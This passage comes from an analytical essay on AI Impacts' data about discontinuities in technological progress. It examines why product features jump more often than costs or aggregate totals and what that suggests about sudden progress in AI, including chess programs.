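To test this, they made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to twenty years ahead, starting from various past dates and using only the six years of data before each one. The errors grew with time about as the model predicted, once it allowed for shocks in neighbouring years to be similar. They found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than a normal distribution implies. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

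We can translate this into AI Impacts' terms. With one data point a year,

size of jump in years = shock ÷ average yearly change

The cost of solar panels fell by about 10 per cent a year, and a typical shock (one standard deviation) was about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. A ten-year jump would need a shock of 1.0, almost seven times the typical size, and the cost would have to fall by two-thirds in a single year. If shocks are independent and normally distributed, this should practically never happen.

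For primary aluminium in the twentieth century, the average fall was only about 2 per cent a year and a typical shock was 0.08. A ten-year jump would need a shock of 0.2, which is 2.5 times the typical size and should occur about once in 160 years. Ordinary noise can therefore produce ten-year jumps in slow trends, even when it can't in fast ones.

Two features of the data limit how much this tells us about jumps. Many of the series are only 15 or 20 years long, so they could easily miss an event that happens once in a century. The rule for keeping a series can also exclude those with jumps, because it required a t-test to show that the cost was falling. This test compares the average yearly change with how much the changes vary. If a cost stays flat except for one sudden drop, the test statistic is exactly 1 however large the drop is, which is too low to pass. But the rule removed only 13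 series, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, so it probably didn't exclude many jumps.

The results suggest that costs often fall fairly smoothly, which fits AI Impacts' finding of no jumps in its three value proxies. But Farmer and Lafond studied only unit costs, so we can't tell from their data whether the size or speed of the same products changed less smoothly.

### Performance that moves in steps

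Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, looked at performance instead of cost. They wanted to help firms predict which of several rival technologies, such as different kinds of battery or computer monitor, would do best. They compared nine models on 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total.

In their own model, Step And Wait, performance stays level for a while and then improves in a step, and both the length of the wait and the size of the step vary. It predicted performance better than the smooth curves forecasters usually use. Technologies with long average waits tended to have large steps, and technologies with many past steps tended to have smaller steps and shorter waits.

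These steps aren't necessarily jumps in AI Impacts' sense, because its formula subtracts the time spent waiting. A large step after a long wait could leave a technology on its old trend.

The two studies' results are consistent with costs moving smoothly and performance moving in steps, but the studies used different technologies and different tests, so the contrast may not come from the kind of measure. Neither study included society-wide totals such as disease deaths. A direct comparison would need subjects chosen without regard to jumps, with a record size or speed, a unit cost and an industry total for each one over the same years.

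## Are jumps in product features easier to measure?

Grace's alternative to the selection explanation is that product features are relatively easy to measure. Someone usually wrote down how long a ship was, whereas the net benefit of a drug or a machine is hard to express as a number. Grace points out that this could make researchers both more inclined to study trends with good data and more likely to find the jumps in them. She adds that for some measures, the team knew from the start that a jump would be hard to find even if there was one.

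Studying more product features doesn't by itself create a false gap, so only the second effect matters. The averages of 4.6 and 0.7 are misleading if the researchers missed more jumps in the other trends, or if poor data and their way of measuring jumps produced extra ones in product features.

### The measures the researchers wanted

The cotton gin shows how the available data affect the choice of trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* (2020) would ideally have tracked what people were trying to improve, which was probably the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton. As the paper explains, that cost depends on much more than speed. A gin could be as simple as a rolling pin and a board, or it could need horses or steam power. Some gins required especially skilled workers, some injured the people using them, and Whitney's damaged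 the fibre. The paper instead uses pounds of cotton per person per day, which people at the time often reported.

For books, the researchers lacked data on pages per worker, so they used the output of most of a continent, which is further from the product itself. So researchers who choose measures with good data don't always end up closer to product features.

### How many jumps would have to be missing?

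If jumps were as common in other trends as in product features, at 4.6 per trend, the 22 other trends would contain about 100 jumps. AI Impacts found 15, so it would have missed about 85, even if it had found every jump in product features.

Any missing jumps would most likely be in the seven trends that have too little data to fit a line or an exponential, none of which has a recorded jump. If all seven are outside product features, each would need about 12 missing jumps to close the gap with product features, more than the 11 that AI Impacts found in the trend with the most jumps. If each had 4.6 jumps, the average outside product features would rise from 0.7 to 2.1.

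Leaving the seven out is a more neutral correction. Product features then have 4.6 jumps per trend and the others 1.0, so the ratio falls from almost 7 to a little under 5. (The firing rate of guns is probably one of the seven, in which case the averages are 4.9 and 0.9.) The difference in the share of trends with any jump changes more. The share stays at 81 per cent for product features but rises from 32 to 47 per cent for the others, and the p-value from Fisher's test rises from 0.003 to 0.05.

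Jumps are perhaps most likely to have been missed among the value proxies, which Grace describes as particularly hard to measure. None of the three had a jump, but that could be chance. Across all the trends, 53 per cent had at least one jump, so three typical trends would all lack one about one time in ten.

### Longer and denser records

Some trends have longer records, which leaves more time for a jump to occur. Structure heights go back thousands of years and the naval records cover 239 years, while the chess ratings cover only 34. AlexNet, a program that did unusually well in an image-recognition contest in 2012, had just two earlier years of results to compare with, the minimum AI Impacts accepts.

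Naval tonnage had 11 jumps in 239 years, or one about every 22 years. At that rate, the 34 years of data on chess programs would contain 1.6 jumps on average, with about a 21 per cent chance of none. The 99 years of data on American syphilis deaths would contain 4.6 on average, with about a 1 per cent chance of none. The absence of jumps in syphilis deaths is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference from naval tonnage than the absence of jumps in chess, which is weak evidence.

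Counting only the jumps since 1900 removes some of the difference in length. Trends outside product features have nine of these jumps, or 0.4 per trend. Product features have at least 21, or 1.3 per trend, even though the ship records end in 1876. The ratio is then at least 3, well below 7 but still a clear difference.

The number of jumps found also depends on the number of data points. In AI Impacts' list of naval records, six ships between 1756 and 1852 count as jumps in tonnage, of 10 to 41 years each. If only the figures for 1637, 1701, 1756, 1804 and 1852 had survived, about one per half-century, we would find only two jumps, of about 61 and 82 years. These estimates compare the 1804 ship with a straight-line trend and the 1852 ship with an exponential one.

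Sparse data could therefore easily explain why a trend has few jumps. It explains a lack of large jumps less well, because it makes several small advances look like one bigger advance.

### The same gain can count as 4 years or 400

The size of a jump in years depends on how fast the trend was growing before it. Suppose a record rises fivefold within a year. If it had been growing by 0.4 per cent a year, as naval tonnage had before the Great Eastern, the old trend would have needed

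ln 5 ÷ ln 1.004 ≈ 403 years

to deliver that gain. It took one, so the jump is 402 years. If the record had been growing by 35 per cent a year, the old trend would have needed only 5.4 years. The gain is then 4.4 years early, which is too little to count as a jump.

| Past growth per year | Example | Size of a fivefold gain in one year | Gain needed in one year for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
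| 0.05% | Cotton gins before 1747 | about 3,200 years | 0.6% |
| 0.4% | Naval tonnage, 1637–1855 | 402 years | 4.5% |
| 4% | Cotton gins after 1747 | 40 years | 54% |
| 11% | Telecommunications in the 1970s | 14 years | 3.2-fold |
| 35% | Hypothetical | 4.4 years | 27-fold |

The altitude record shows the same effect within a single trend. In 1803 a balloon reached 7,280 metres, at most 82 per cent higher than the 1784 record of 4,000 metres, which AI Impacts counts as 1,693 years of progress. In 1944 a V-2 rocket more than doubled the record, from 85,000 to 174,600 metres, which AI Impacts counts as 11 years.

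When a trend is slow, even a small gain can count as a jump. The Britannia of 1762 was at most 3 per cent larger than the record warship of 1756. But record tonnage had grown by only about 4.4 tons a year since 1637, so the extra 69 tons put the ship about ten years ahead of the trend.

Whitney's cotton gin looks modest partly because two poorly documented earlier gins raise the estimated growth rate from about 0.05 to about 4 per cent a year. At the higher rate, AI Impacts puts an improved version of Whitney's gin, a roughly threefold gain over the previous record, 23 years ahead of the trend. At the lower rate, the same gain would be a jump of more than 2,000 years.

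Years of progress are a good measure of how wrong a forecast would have been. Someone who extended the altitude trend in 1802 would have been off by centuries. But years of progress are a poor measure of an advance's size, and comparing trends this way makes slow ones look more prone to jumps than fast ones.

Several product features grew slowly. Ship tonnage grew by less than half a per cent a year, and structure heights by about 0.01 per cent a year before the pyramids. Outside product features, the energy of explosives, the brightness of artificial light, and book production also grew by less than 1 per cent a year before their first large jumps. These three trends account for six of the seven large jumps outside product features.

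Large jumps therefore seem to be more common in slow-growing trends in every category, and differences in growth rate may explain part of the gap between categories. It's unclear how much they explain, because AI Impacts didn't compare product features with other trends that had grown equally fast.

When a trend speeds up, a gain of the same size counts as fewer years of progress. Argon flashes increased light intensity roughly 150-fold, which equaled 1,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. At the pace of the following 65 years, another 150-fold gain would have equaled less than eight years of progress.

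### How poor data create jumps

Poor data can also produce jumps that never happened. Estimates of book production before printing are especially prone to this, because production grew slowly and there is only one estimate per century. With a doubling time of 104 years, an estimate just 7 per cent too high appears ten years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls the manuscript estimates "extremely non-robust" because they depend on so many correction factors.

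Suppose output grew at a steady rate, but each century's estimate had a typical error of 30 per cent. An underestimate followed by an overestimate would look like a sudden rise. If the errors were independent, about 6 per cent of the data points would appear to be jumps of at least 100 years, and about 44 per cent jumps of at least ten years. If output doubled every two years instead, errors of the same size would typically shift a point by little more than a year.

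Gaps in the data can create jumps in faster trends too. The telecommunications chart that AI Impacts used leaves out minor improvements, and it makes optical fibre look 27 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the most advanced coaxial (copper) system of 1975 carried 274 million bits per second with about one kilometre between repeaters, the devices that boost the signal. According to AI Impacts, the first commercial fibre system carried 45 million bits per second with up to ten kilometres between repeaters. Multiplying speed by distance gives 274 for copper and 450 for fibre, a gain of 64 per cent, or about five years of progress at 11 per cent a year.

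False jumps would help to explain the gap only if they were more common among product features than among other trends. Some of the jumps in product features probably are false. The pyramids of Djoser and Meidum account for six jumps, all measured against a very patchy record of earlier buildings. Without those six, product features would average 4.2 jumps per trend. But if we also remove the five jumps in book production, the worst data among the other trends, the average for those trends falls to 0.5 and the ratio between the two averages rises to about 9.

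### Trends that changed shape

Ten of the trends sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential, and all ten had jumps. Grace found that the 20 trends that looked consistently linear or consistently exponential were about half as likely to have jumps. If that means ten of the 20 had jumps, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time.

A curve that fits the past badly will often miss the next point too, so some of these jumps may just be poor predictions. But the jump could also come first and change the record's shape, since a flat record that suddenly shoots up looks more like an exponential than it did before. Long records have more time both to jump and to change shape, which would link the two even if neither caused the other.

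AI Impacts also wasn't entirely consistent about which curves it allowed. For telecommunications it preferred a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. This removed the apparent jump from optical fibre and two or three later ones that depended on how one divided the data. But AI Impacts still counted the 19 naval jumps, although they also disappear with a hyperbola, which fits the data better.

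### Why most jumps came after 1800

Most of the jumps happened after 1800, as did 14 of the 15 events that caused robust jumps. The exception is the Pyramid of Djoser. Grace suggests this could be an effect of measurement, since far more data exist for recent centuries and she didn't count a jump as robust without a clear earlier trend. It could also be because progress has sped up.

If better records were the main reason, we might expect robust jumps to have kept becoming more common. But seven of the nine events that caused robust jumps since 1900 happened by 1960. This is weak evidence, since nine events scattered at random over 120 years would be at least this concentrated in the first half about 9 per cent of the time. Faster progress doesn't have to mean more jumps either, because it makes each year of progress a larger gain, so a jump needs a bigger advance.

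The concentration after 1800 probably doesn't explain why product features jump more often. Data for many of the other trends, including superconductors, particle accelerators and chess programs, begin only in the twentieth century. If recent data explained the difference, these trends should have an advantage.

### Well-measured trends that stayed smooth

If product features jump more often only because their data are better, other trends with good data should jump about as often. Eight trends outside product features have fairly good records: chess ratings, American syphilis deaths, airspeed, land speed, the warmest superconductor, and three measures of particle accelerators. Together they have five jumps, or 0.6 per trend, almost the same as the average for all trends outside product features and far below the 4.6 per trend for product features.

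The chess data are especially good. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against each other in thousands of games on standard hardware. The largest jump, in 2008, put ratings four years ahead of the trend. Faster computers account for part of that jump, because the association started using them at about the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

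Syphilis deaths are also well documented. Peterman and Kidd's *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968-2015* (2019) uses death certificates, which show a fall from 586 deaths in 1968 to 94 in 1984. The kind of jump AI Impacts looked for would be hard to miss in such data.

The three accelerator trends are less informative than they seem because AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) calculated them all from one published chart. If we count them as a single trend, the well-measured group has five jumps in six trends, or 0.8 per trend.

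The faster a trend is moving, the larger a change must also be to count as a ten-year jump. Syphilis deaths fell by about 11 per cent a year between 1968 and 1984, so a ten-year jump would have required a fall of about 72 per cent in a single year. For ship tonnage, the threshold was a gain of only 4.5 per cent. These smooth trends are therefore good evidence that better data alone wouldn't close the gap, but weaker evidence that product features advance in larger steps.

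### How to separate measurement from a real difference

One test would be to make the product-feature data as sparse and error-prone as the rest. Researchers could remove data points from every well-recorded product feature until it had the same number, over the same number of years, as a typical trend of another kind. They could then add errors of a realistic size and count the jumps again. If the average fell from 4.6 to about 0.7, measurement would be enough to explain the gap. The effect could be substantial, since thinning the naval records reduced six jumps to two.

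Better data on costs and performance would also help. Yearly workshop accounts, for example, might show how many pages a scribe or printer produced in an hour and how much each page cost. If each new series had several jumps, the lack of jumps in the three value proxies would look like a failure to measure them.

Researchers should record each advance as a percentage gain as well as in years of progress. Grace says she would still like to know the full range of step sizes in a trend, including the small ones. With those figures, researchers could limit the comparison to product features and other trends that had been growing at a similar rate. If product features still took larger steps, neither slow growth nor the choice of unit could be the reason.

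## Would the gap remain if the data were perfect?

Even with complete yearly records for every trend, we might expect more jumps in product features, for two reasons. First, people have probably already taken the easy gains in measures that many work hard to improve, while a single sponsor can transform a measure that few people pursue. Second, averaging smooths out jumps in industry-wide trends, because an invention can break a record on the day it first works but changes an industry's output only as fast as people adopt it.

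### Easy gains in crowded fields

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the reasoning behind the effort explanation in a September 2021 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would advance smoothly. Christiano based much of his case on how technology usually improves.

He argues that valuable improvements usually take a lot of work and that larger rewards usually attract more people. He regards the first claim as a strong fact about technology and the second as a slightly weaker fact about society. If both are true, large gains that take little work should rarely go undiscovered for long in a field with large rewards. Most of the remaining gains are small and take a lot of work, so progress looks smooth.

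Christiano expects fast changes to be common in features that nobody is trying to improve. He also expects a jump when effort itself jumps. One example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. DeepMind, a large laboratory, had taken on a problem where individual programmers had written the best programs. Christiano thinks that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress, though he admits that he doesn't know the history in much detail.

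He guesses that big jumps account for about 10 per cent of logarithmic progress on computing problems that people care about. Grace found that large robust jumps contributed 16 per cent of logarithmic progress in her average trend. The two figures are surprisingly close, but they are based on different definitions of a jump, and people suspected most of Grace's trends of jumping.

Product features are a natural place to look for neglected gains. A shipowner wants profit, and size is only one way to get it, so he will usually stop short of the largest ship that a yard could build. For a feature like this,

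record = technical limit × largest share of that limit that anyone has paid for

Suppose the technical limit grows by 1 per cent a year and builders normally stop at a fifth of it. A sponsor who builds to the limit raises the record fivefold, putting it about 160 years ahead of the trend, without any new technology. If builders normally reach 95 per cent of the limit, the same sponsor can get only about four years ahead.

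In the example, the sponsor's record would also last a long time, because ordinary builders still stop at a fifth of the limit and would need about 160 years to match it. The records set by the tallest pyramid, the Great Eastern, the Eiffel Tower and the Paris Gun all stood for more than twenty years. By contrast, other researchers beat the 1987 superconductor record within about a year.

Rick Korzekwa, a researcher on the AI Impacts project, supports this account for ships and structures. His *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) leaves out many of the records in ship size and structure height because he doesn't consider them mainly technological. He thinks they happened because someone had the means and the desire to build something large with materials and methods that already existed. Ships and structures account for most of the jumps in product features,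 so sponsors' wishes could explain a large part of the gap. But Korzekwa's explanation of these records is an impression, and he doesn't count how many it applies to.

Builders can also set a record in one feature by sacrificing others. Korzekwa observes that the first version of a new technology is almost always bad in practice, because its makers focus on what they need to reach the milestone. For example, a wartime bomber needed range to fly across the Atlantic but could give up the ability to carry bombs. The first steamship to cross the ocean was slower than a fast sailing ship.

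A measure of overall value includes what builders sacrifice to improve a single feature. If a new aeroplane doubles the record for range but carries half the load, the product of range and load doesn't change. So we should expect more jumps in single features than in measures that combine several of them, even if builders work equally hard on both.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks arguments for smooth progress sound plausible but often fail. In the summary given in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he replies that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time on the measures they cared about. Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in energy per weight but perhaps not in cost-effectiveness, and a forecaster in 1940 would have had to know which measure mattered.

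He also argues that a small change in a design can produce a large change in what it does. In a nuclear reactor, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Factors of 0.999 and 1.001 differ by only 0.2 per cent, but after 10,000 rounds the first has reduced the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its original rate and the second has increased it about 22,000-fold.

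According to Yudkowsky, an invention nearly always has an earlier version with most of the same ideas. The first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, for example, could almost do so an hour earlier. But a version with 95 per cent of the ideas may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. He points out that no digital currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year before it.

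The reactor is the better example. The number of Bitcoin transactions started at zero, so AI Impacts' rules would exclude Bitcoin's first appearance. The comparison also mixes the quality of an invention with its popularity, which can depend on who is first.

Christiano accepts that some technologies are necessarily much better than their predecessors as soon as they work, but he thinks this is rare. More often, a new technology starts out worse than the old one, improves faster, and overtakes it when the two are similar. The first intercontinental missile is an exception.

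The two men agree more about broad totals. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its trend through major advances in AI, because some quantities tend to return to trend after sudden disruptions. He attributes this partly to regulation and slow adoption, which limit what a better technology can do. Designing a vaccine may take a day, but approval takes far longer, so even instant design would hardly speed up delivery. His objection to smoothness therefore applies more to individual technologies than to the totals that AI Impacts found mostly smooth.

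### Does effort explain the cases?

Grace leaves open whether jumps are less likely when people put more effort directly into improving a measure, and whether jumps arise easily in measures that people don't care about. Her categories give Christiano's argument some support, because performance and value proxies, which are closer to what people want, had few jumps or none, while trends in the size of some object averaged more than five jumps.

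This support is weaker than it looks because it depends on how the trends are labeled. Speed across the Atlantic counts as a feature, but people competed over it directly. The fastest regular liner held a title, the Blue Riband, and the *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize for a transatlantic flight. Counting these trends as performance proxies, as before, reverses the contrast in large robust events.

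Several valuable measures jumped even though people had worked on them for a long time.

| Measure | Earlier effort | Jump (years) | Why a large gain remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger speed across the Atlantic, 1919 | Shipping lines had made their liners faster for about 80 years | 351 | Aeroplanes had lacked the range |
| Message speed across the Atlantic, 1858 | Two attempts at a cable had failed | 2,085 | A partial cable carried no messages across |
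| Bridge span, 1931 | Engineers had built long suspension bridges for decades | 132 | A new theory allowed a much lighter deck |
| Energy per weight of explosive, 1945 | Chemical explosives had improved for about a thousand years | about 7,000 | Nuclear energy was a new source, and spending rose sharply |
| Warmest superconductor, 1987 | Physicists had raised the record for decades, mostly with alloys | 140 | Few had tried the right kind of oxide |

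Christiano's argument can explain the nuclear case fairly easily, because builders' effort also increased suddenly. The superconductor case is harder to explain, and it suggests that a field can be crowded overall while hardly anyone is working on the best method.

If experts can't tell which method will work, they can fail to pursue a large gain even when it would be very valuable. Korzekwa's essay suggests that this uncertainty is common. He found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work right up to a major advance. Few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to work. He attributes a delay of about ten years in developing penicillin largely to scepticism and misunderstanding.

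Investors can make the same mistake. After the first Atlantic cable failed in 1858, the public lost confidence, and Cyrus West Field couldn't raise enough money for another until 1864, even though the potential value of fast messages hadn't changed. So value is a poor substitute for measuring builders' effort directly.

But other evidence in Korzekwa's essay favours Christiano. Korzekwa was often surprised to find that lesser-known improvements just before a famous invention eliminated or greatly reduced its apparent jump. We would expect this if several groups had been working on the same valuable problem. Most of his cases come from AI Impacts' list of suggested jumps, though, so they share its selection problems. He gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of his generalisations is mostly wrong.

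A lack of effort is the main explanation for perhaps three of the eight large robust events in product features. The Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern and the Paris Gun fit the idea that one sponsor can transform a neglected feature. The four Atlantic crossings and the George Washington Bridge mostly had other causes. Lack of effort probably explains more of the smaller and less clear jumps, since so many of those are in ships and structures.

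Warships complicate even that. The Royal Navy built large ships throughout the 239 years of the data, so ship size wasn't a neglected feature in the ordinary sense. The navy's steady effort may have kept the 19 jumps moderate without preventing them, unless the jumps only reflect the choice of curve used for the trend.

A proper test of the effort explanation needs a measure of effort that doesn't depend on whether a jump occurred. Otherwise, anyone can explain a jump afterward by calling the field neglected, or explain the lack of one by calling it crowded. Before looking at each trend, researchers could estimate how many teams worked on the measure, how much they spent, and how much that spending varied from year to year. If product features jumped no more often than other measures with similar effort, the effort explanation would account for the gap.

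### A machine that is five times better

Averaging could create a gap even if builders put the same effort into everything. Suppose each machine in an industry produces one unit a day, and the industry's output has grown by 2 per cent a year. Someone then builds a machine that produces five units. If the record for a single machine had also been growing by 2 per cent a year, the jump in that record after one year is

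ln 5 ÷ ln 1.02 − 1 ≈ 80 years

Now suppose the industry replaces its machines evenly over 20 years, and nothing else changes. After the first year, 5 per cent of the machines are new, and total output is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 times what it was. The old trend would have taken about nine years to reach that 20 per cent gain, so output is about eight years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as a jump.

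The second year adds the same number of new machines, but output is already higher, so it rises by only 17 per cent. The percentage gain shrinks each year after that. After 20 years, output has also risen fivefold, so the invention eventually has the same effect on both measures, but only the record for a single machine jumps.

The result depends on how fast people adopt the machine and how fast output was already growing. The table shows how far the first year departs from the trend, in years of progress. The top row also gives the jump in the single-machine record.

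| Time to replace all machines | Earlier growth 0.5% a year | Earlier growth 2% a year | Earlier growth 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 322 | 80 | 32 |
| 4 years | 138 | 34 | 13 |
| 10 years | 66 | 16 | 6 |
| 20 years | 36 | 8 | 3 |
| 40 years | 18 | 4 | 1 |

Slow adoption always makes the departure smaller, but it doesn't prevent a jump when earlier growth was slow. In an industry growing by half a per cent a year, even a 40-year transition starts with a jump of 18 years. Medieval book production grew almost as slowly, which helps explain its jumps.

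Steady adoption is a simplification, because new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If use of the machine rises from 10 to 90 per cent over 20 years along such an S-shaped curve, output gets only about three years ahead of a 2 per cent trend in its year of fastest growth, but the first machine still causes the whole 80-year jump in the record.

Better data could therefore make the gap larger. With figures only every five years, the industry's output would seem to double at once, a jump of 30 years. Yearly figures would show five smaller gains, none of them a jump. The single-machine record would look sudden in both cases.

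### How long adoption takes

Farmers can adopt a new technology quickly if it is easy to try and clearly profitable. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which yielded roughly 15 to 20 per cent more grain than ordinary varieties. In each area, the share of corn land planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve. It rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about four years in Iowa, while farmers in parts of the South began much later and switched more slowly. Griliches attributed much of the difference to how profitable the new seed was in each place.

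Hybrid seed was at most a fifth better than the seed it replaced. At Iowa's pace of adoption, about 27 per cent of the land would have switched in the fastest year, raising the average yield by 4 or 5 per cent. That would be only about a year ahead of a trend growing by 2 per cent a year, but about 20 years ahead of one growing by 0.2 per cent. A fivefold improvement adopted at the same pace would have caused a clear jump in total output.

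Factories took much longer to adopt electric motors. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took about another twenty years to reach half. Owners already had working steam engines, with shafts and belts to carry the power to each machine. They got the full benefit of electric motors only after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

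The share of power from electric motors therefore grew by about 2.3 percentage points a year. Even if electrification had made a factory five times as productive, which is far too generous, that pace would have raised total output by no more than about 9 per cent a year. That would have put an industry that normally grew by 2 per cent a year about three years ahead of its trend.

Railways show that even a widely adopted technology can have a limited effect on a total. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Robert Fogel (1964) estimated how much more it would have cost to ship American farm products in 1890 by canal, river and wagon. He put the saving from railways at less than 3 per cent of national output, about a year of growth at the time. Trains were far faster than wagons, but shipping was a small part of the economy, and water transport was a fairly good substitute. Fogel's estimate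 doesn't cover passengers' time or everything else railways made possible, so the full effect was probably larger.

Hybrid corn and electric motors are only two examples, and both are famous because they eventually succeeded. They show that adoption can take from a few years to several decades, so averaging won't always hide a jump. Averaging should hide jumps most when the improvement is modest, adoption is slow, and the total was already growing quickly.

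### Products with many parts

Averaging can also happen inside a single product. Suppose a machine has ten equally expensive parts, and the cost of one falls by 80 per cent. The total cost falls by 8 per cent, which is about four years of progress if costs had been falling by 2 per cent a year. If the machine had only two equally expensive parts, the same drop in the cost of one would cut the total by 40 per cent, or about 25 years of progress.

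Grace wonders whether trends become smoother as they depend on more parts. If so, the maximum energy stored in a fuel should jump more than the maximum power of an engine, which should jump more than the maximum speed of a car. She finds this intuitive but notes that the eight trends in basic physics didn't jump especially often. The size of ships, which have many more parts, jumped far more.

James McNerney, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*, studied a mathematical model in which changing one part forces designers to change others. At each step, the designer picks a part and tries random new costs for it and for the parts it affects. The designer keeps the change only if the combined cost of those parts falls. If every change affects d parts, then after many attempts

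cost ∝ attempts^(−1 ÷ (γ × d))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a part. If γ is 1 and each part is independent (d = 1), ten times as many attempts reduce the cost by 90 per cent. If each change affects three parts, they reduce it by only 54 per cent, because a designer rarely finds three good changes at once.

More interaction between parts makes progress slower in this model, but not necessarily smoother. If some parts affect more of the others, a few of the most connected ones can limit how much the whole design improves. The cost may then stay level for a long time and drop suddenly when the designer improves one of them. Progress is steadier when many parts limit it equally, because the improvements average out.

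The model is more relevant to cost and performance than to size. To lower a product's cost, a designer has to find a cheaper combination of parts, whereas a sponsor can often get a taller tower by paying for more of the same material. This could explain why complicated products still have frequent jumps in size. But McNerney and colleagues didn't compare categories of measures, so we can't tell from their model how much of AI Impacts' gap comes from the number of parts.

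### When a narrow trend overtakes a broad one

Grace would expect broader measures to be smoother, with the top speed of Volkswagens jumping more than that of all cars, and the top speed of all cars jumping more than that of all vehicles. But she also notices that a broad record can bend sharply when a fast-improving technology overtakes the rest.

Suppose an established technology improves by 1 per cent a year, while a new one starts a tenth as good and improves by 20 per cent a year. The overall record grows by 1 per cent a year until the new technology takes the lead in the fourteenth year. The record then rises by 13 per cent in that year and 20 per cent in the next, which are jumps of about 11 and 17 years. Each technology improved at a steady rate, so a record of either one alone would show no jumps.

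If we add the outputs of the two technologies instead of taking the better one, growth speeds up gradually. It starts at 2.7 per cent a year and takes about 13 years to reach 10.5 per cent, when the two outputs are equal, whereas the record's growth rate changes within a year or two. AI Impacts' researchers would probably have noticed the total accelerating and started a new trend before any single year counted as a jump.

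Korzekwa finds that progress often speeds up after a major advance. The average speed of crossing the Atlantic took roughly 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam, then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards, though he isn't sure the change was sharp. He considers this pattern less reliable than the others. Computer hardware, for example, kept improving smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology.

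The altitude record fits Grace's pattern. The metal pellets of 1957 were far ahead of the trend for all objects, but she thinks they would have been less surprising to someone who had followed only liquid-fuelled rockets. New technologies that have been improving unnoticed elsewhere can break broad records like this one, so some of the jumps in these records would remain even with perfect data.

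## What does the pattern imply for sudden progress in AI?

The historical pattern suggests that an AI system could jump ahead on one test without a comparable jump in AI's effect on the economy. A test score usually measures one ability, much as tonnage measures one property of a ship. Output, employment and the number of firms that use AI combine the effects of many systems and users. If AI follows the pattern of the technologies in AI Impacts' sample, we should expect more jumps in test scores than in these totals.

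This argument by analogy depends on test scores behaving like product features. It is also little help in judging safety, because a jump in one ability could do harm even while every broad measure stays on trend.

### AI Impacts' view of a jump near human-level AI

AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a large jump near human-level AI convincing, but it considers the question open. Grace (2018) announced the project's collection of these arguments in *Will AI see sudden progress?* She noted that many people who had thought about the subject gave substantial probability to a "local takeoff", a rapid rise in the abilities of a single AI system or project, and she suspected she was missing something.

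The project's starting point has held up poorly. In its collection, it called the general rate of jumps "extremely low" and had verified about five jumps equal to ten or more years of progress. By 2020 it had counted 88, although mostly in trends that people had suspected of jumping. Its replies to the arguments about AI have held up better, with one exception.

One of those arguments is that smooth technical progress could cross a threshold where its value rises sharply. AI Impacts responds by imagining a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second, when existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Bullet speed would therefore jump, but the gun would also be much more expensive, so value for money would hardly change.

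That reasoning predicts the historical pattern of jumps in features and smoother progress in value. But it holds only if manufacturers know where the threshold is and roughly how to reach it, and AI developers often don't know what a new model will be able to do. The price of the gun also offsets only the buyer's gain, not the danger to the person the gun is pointed at.

A second argument for sudden progress is that AI skills are uneven. A self-driving car has to handle every situation before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it may detect bicycles far better than people do. Bicycle safety could therefore jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that new processes replace old ones all the time, yet large jumps are rare. It said it would reconsider if it had missed a trend of such jumps in other areas.

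The Atlantic crossings in its own later work look like such a trend. The first telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile each met a minimum requirement and were faster than they needed to be. They are three of Grace's ten large robust events, so this reply is now weaker than it was in 2018.

A third argument is that developers can run many copies of an advanced system as soon as they have one. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it usually replaces a slightly worse audio player on each. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

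AI Impacts also expected narrow measures to jump more than broad ones before it had the data to check. It guessed that miles per dollar would be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and jumpier for scooters than for transport as a whole.

### Chess programs and AlexNet

Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' investigation had a ten-year jump. The best-known event in computer chess is the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts treats the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line. Deep Blue isn't in that series, because it ran on IBM's special machine and the Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware. But programs that improve steadily will pass the best human at some point, and people may experience that as a sudden event.

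AI Impacts gives two sizes for the one small chess jump. Its case study lists a four-year jump in 2008, while its page on human-level AI lists a jump of a little over five years in 2007. The average program on the list gained about 120 rating points when the association introduced faster computers. A player with a 120-point advantage should win about two-thirds of the available points, so the faster hardware alone was a considerable improvement.

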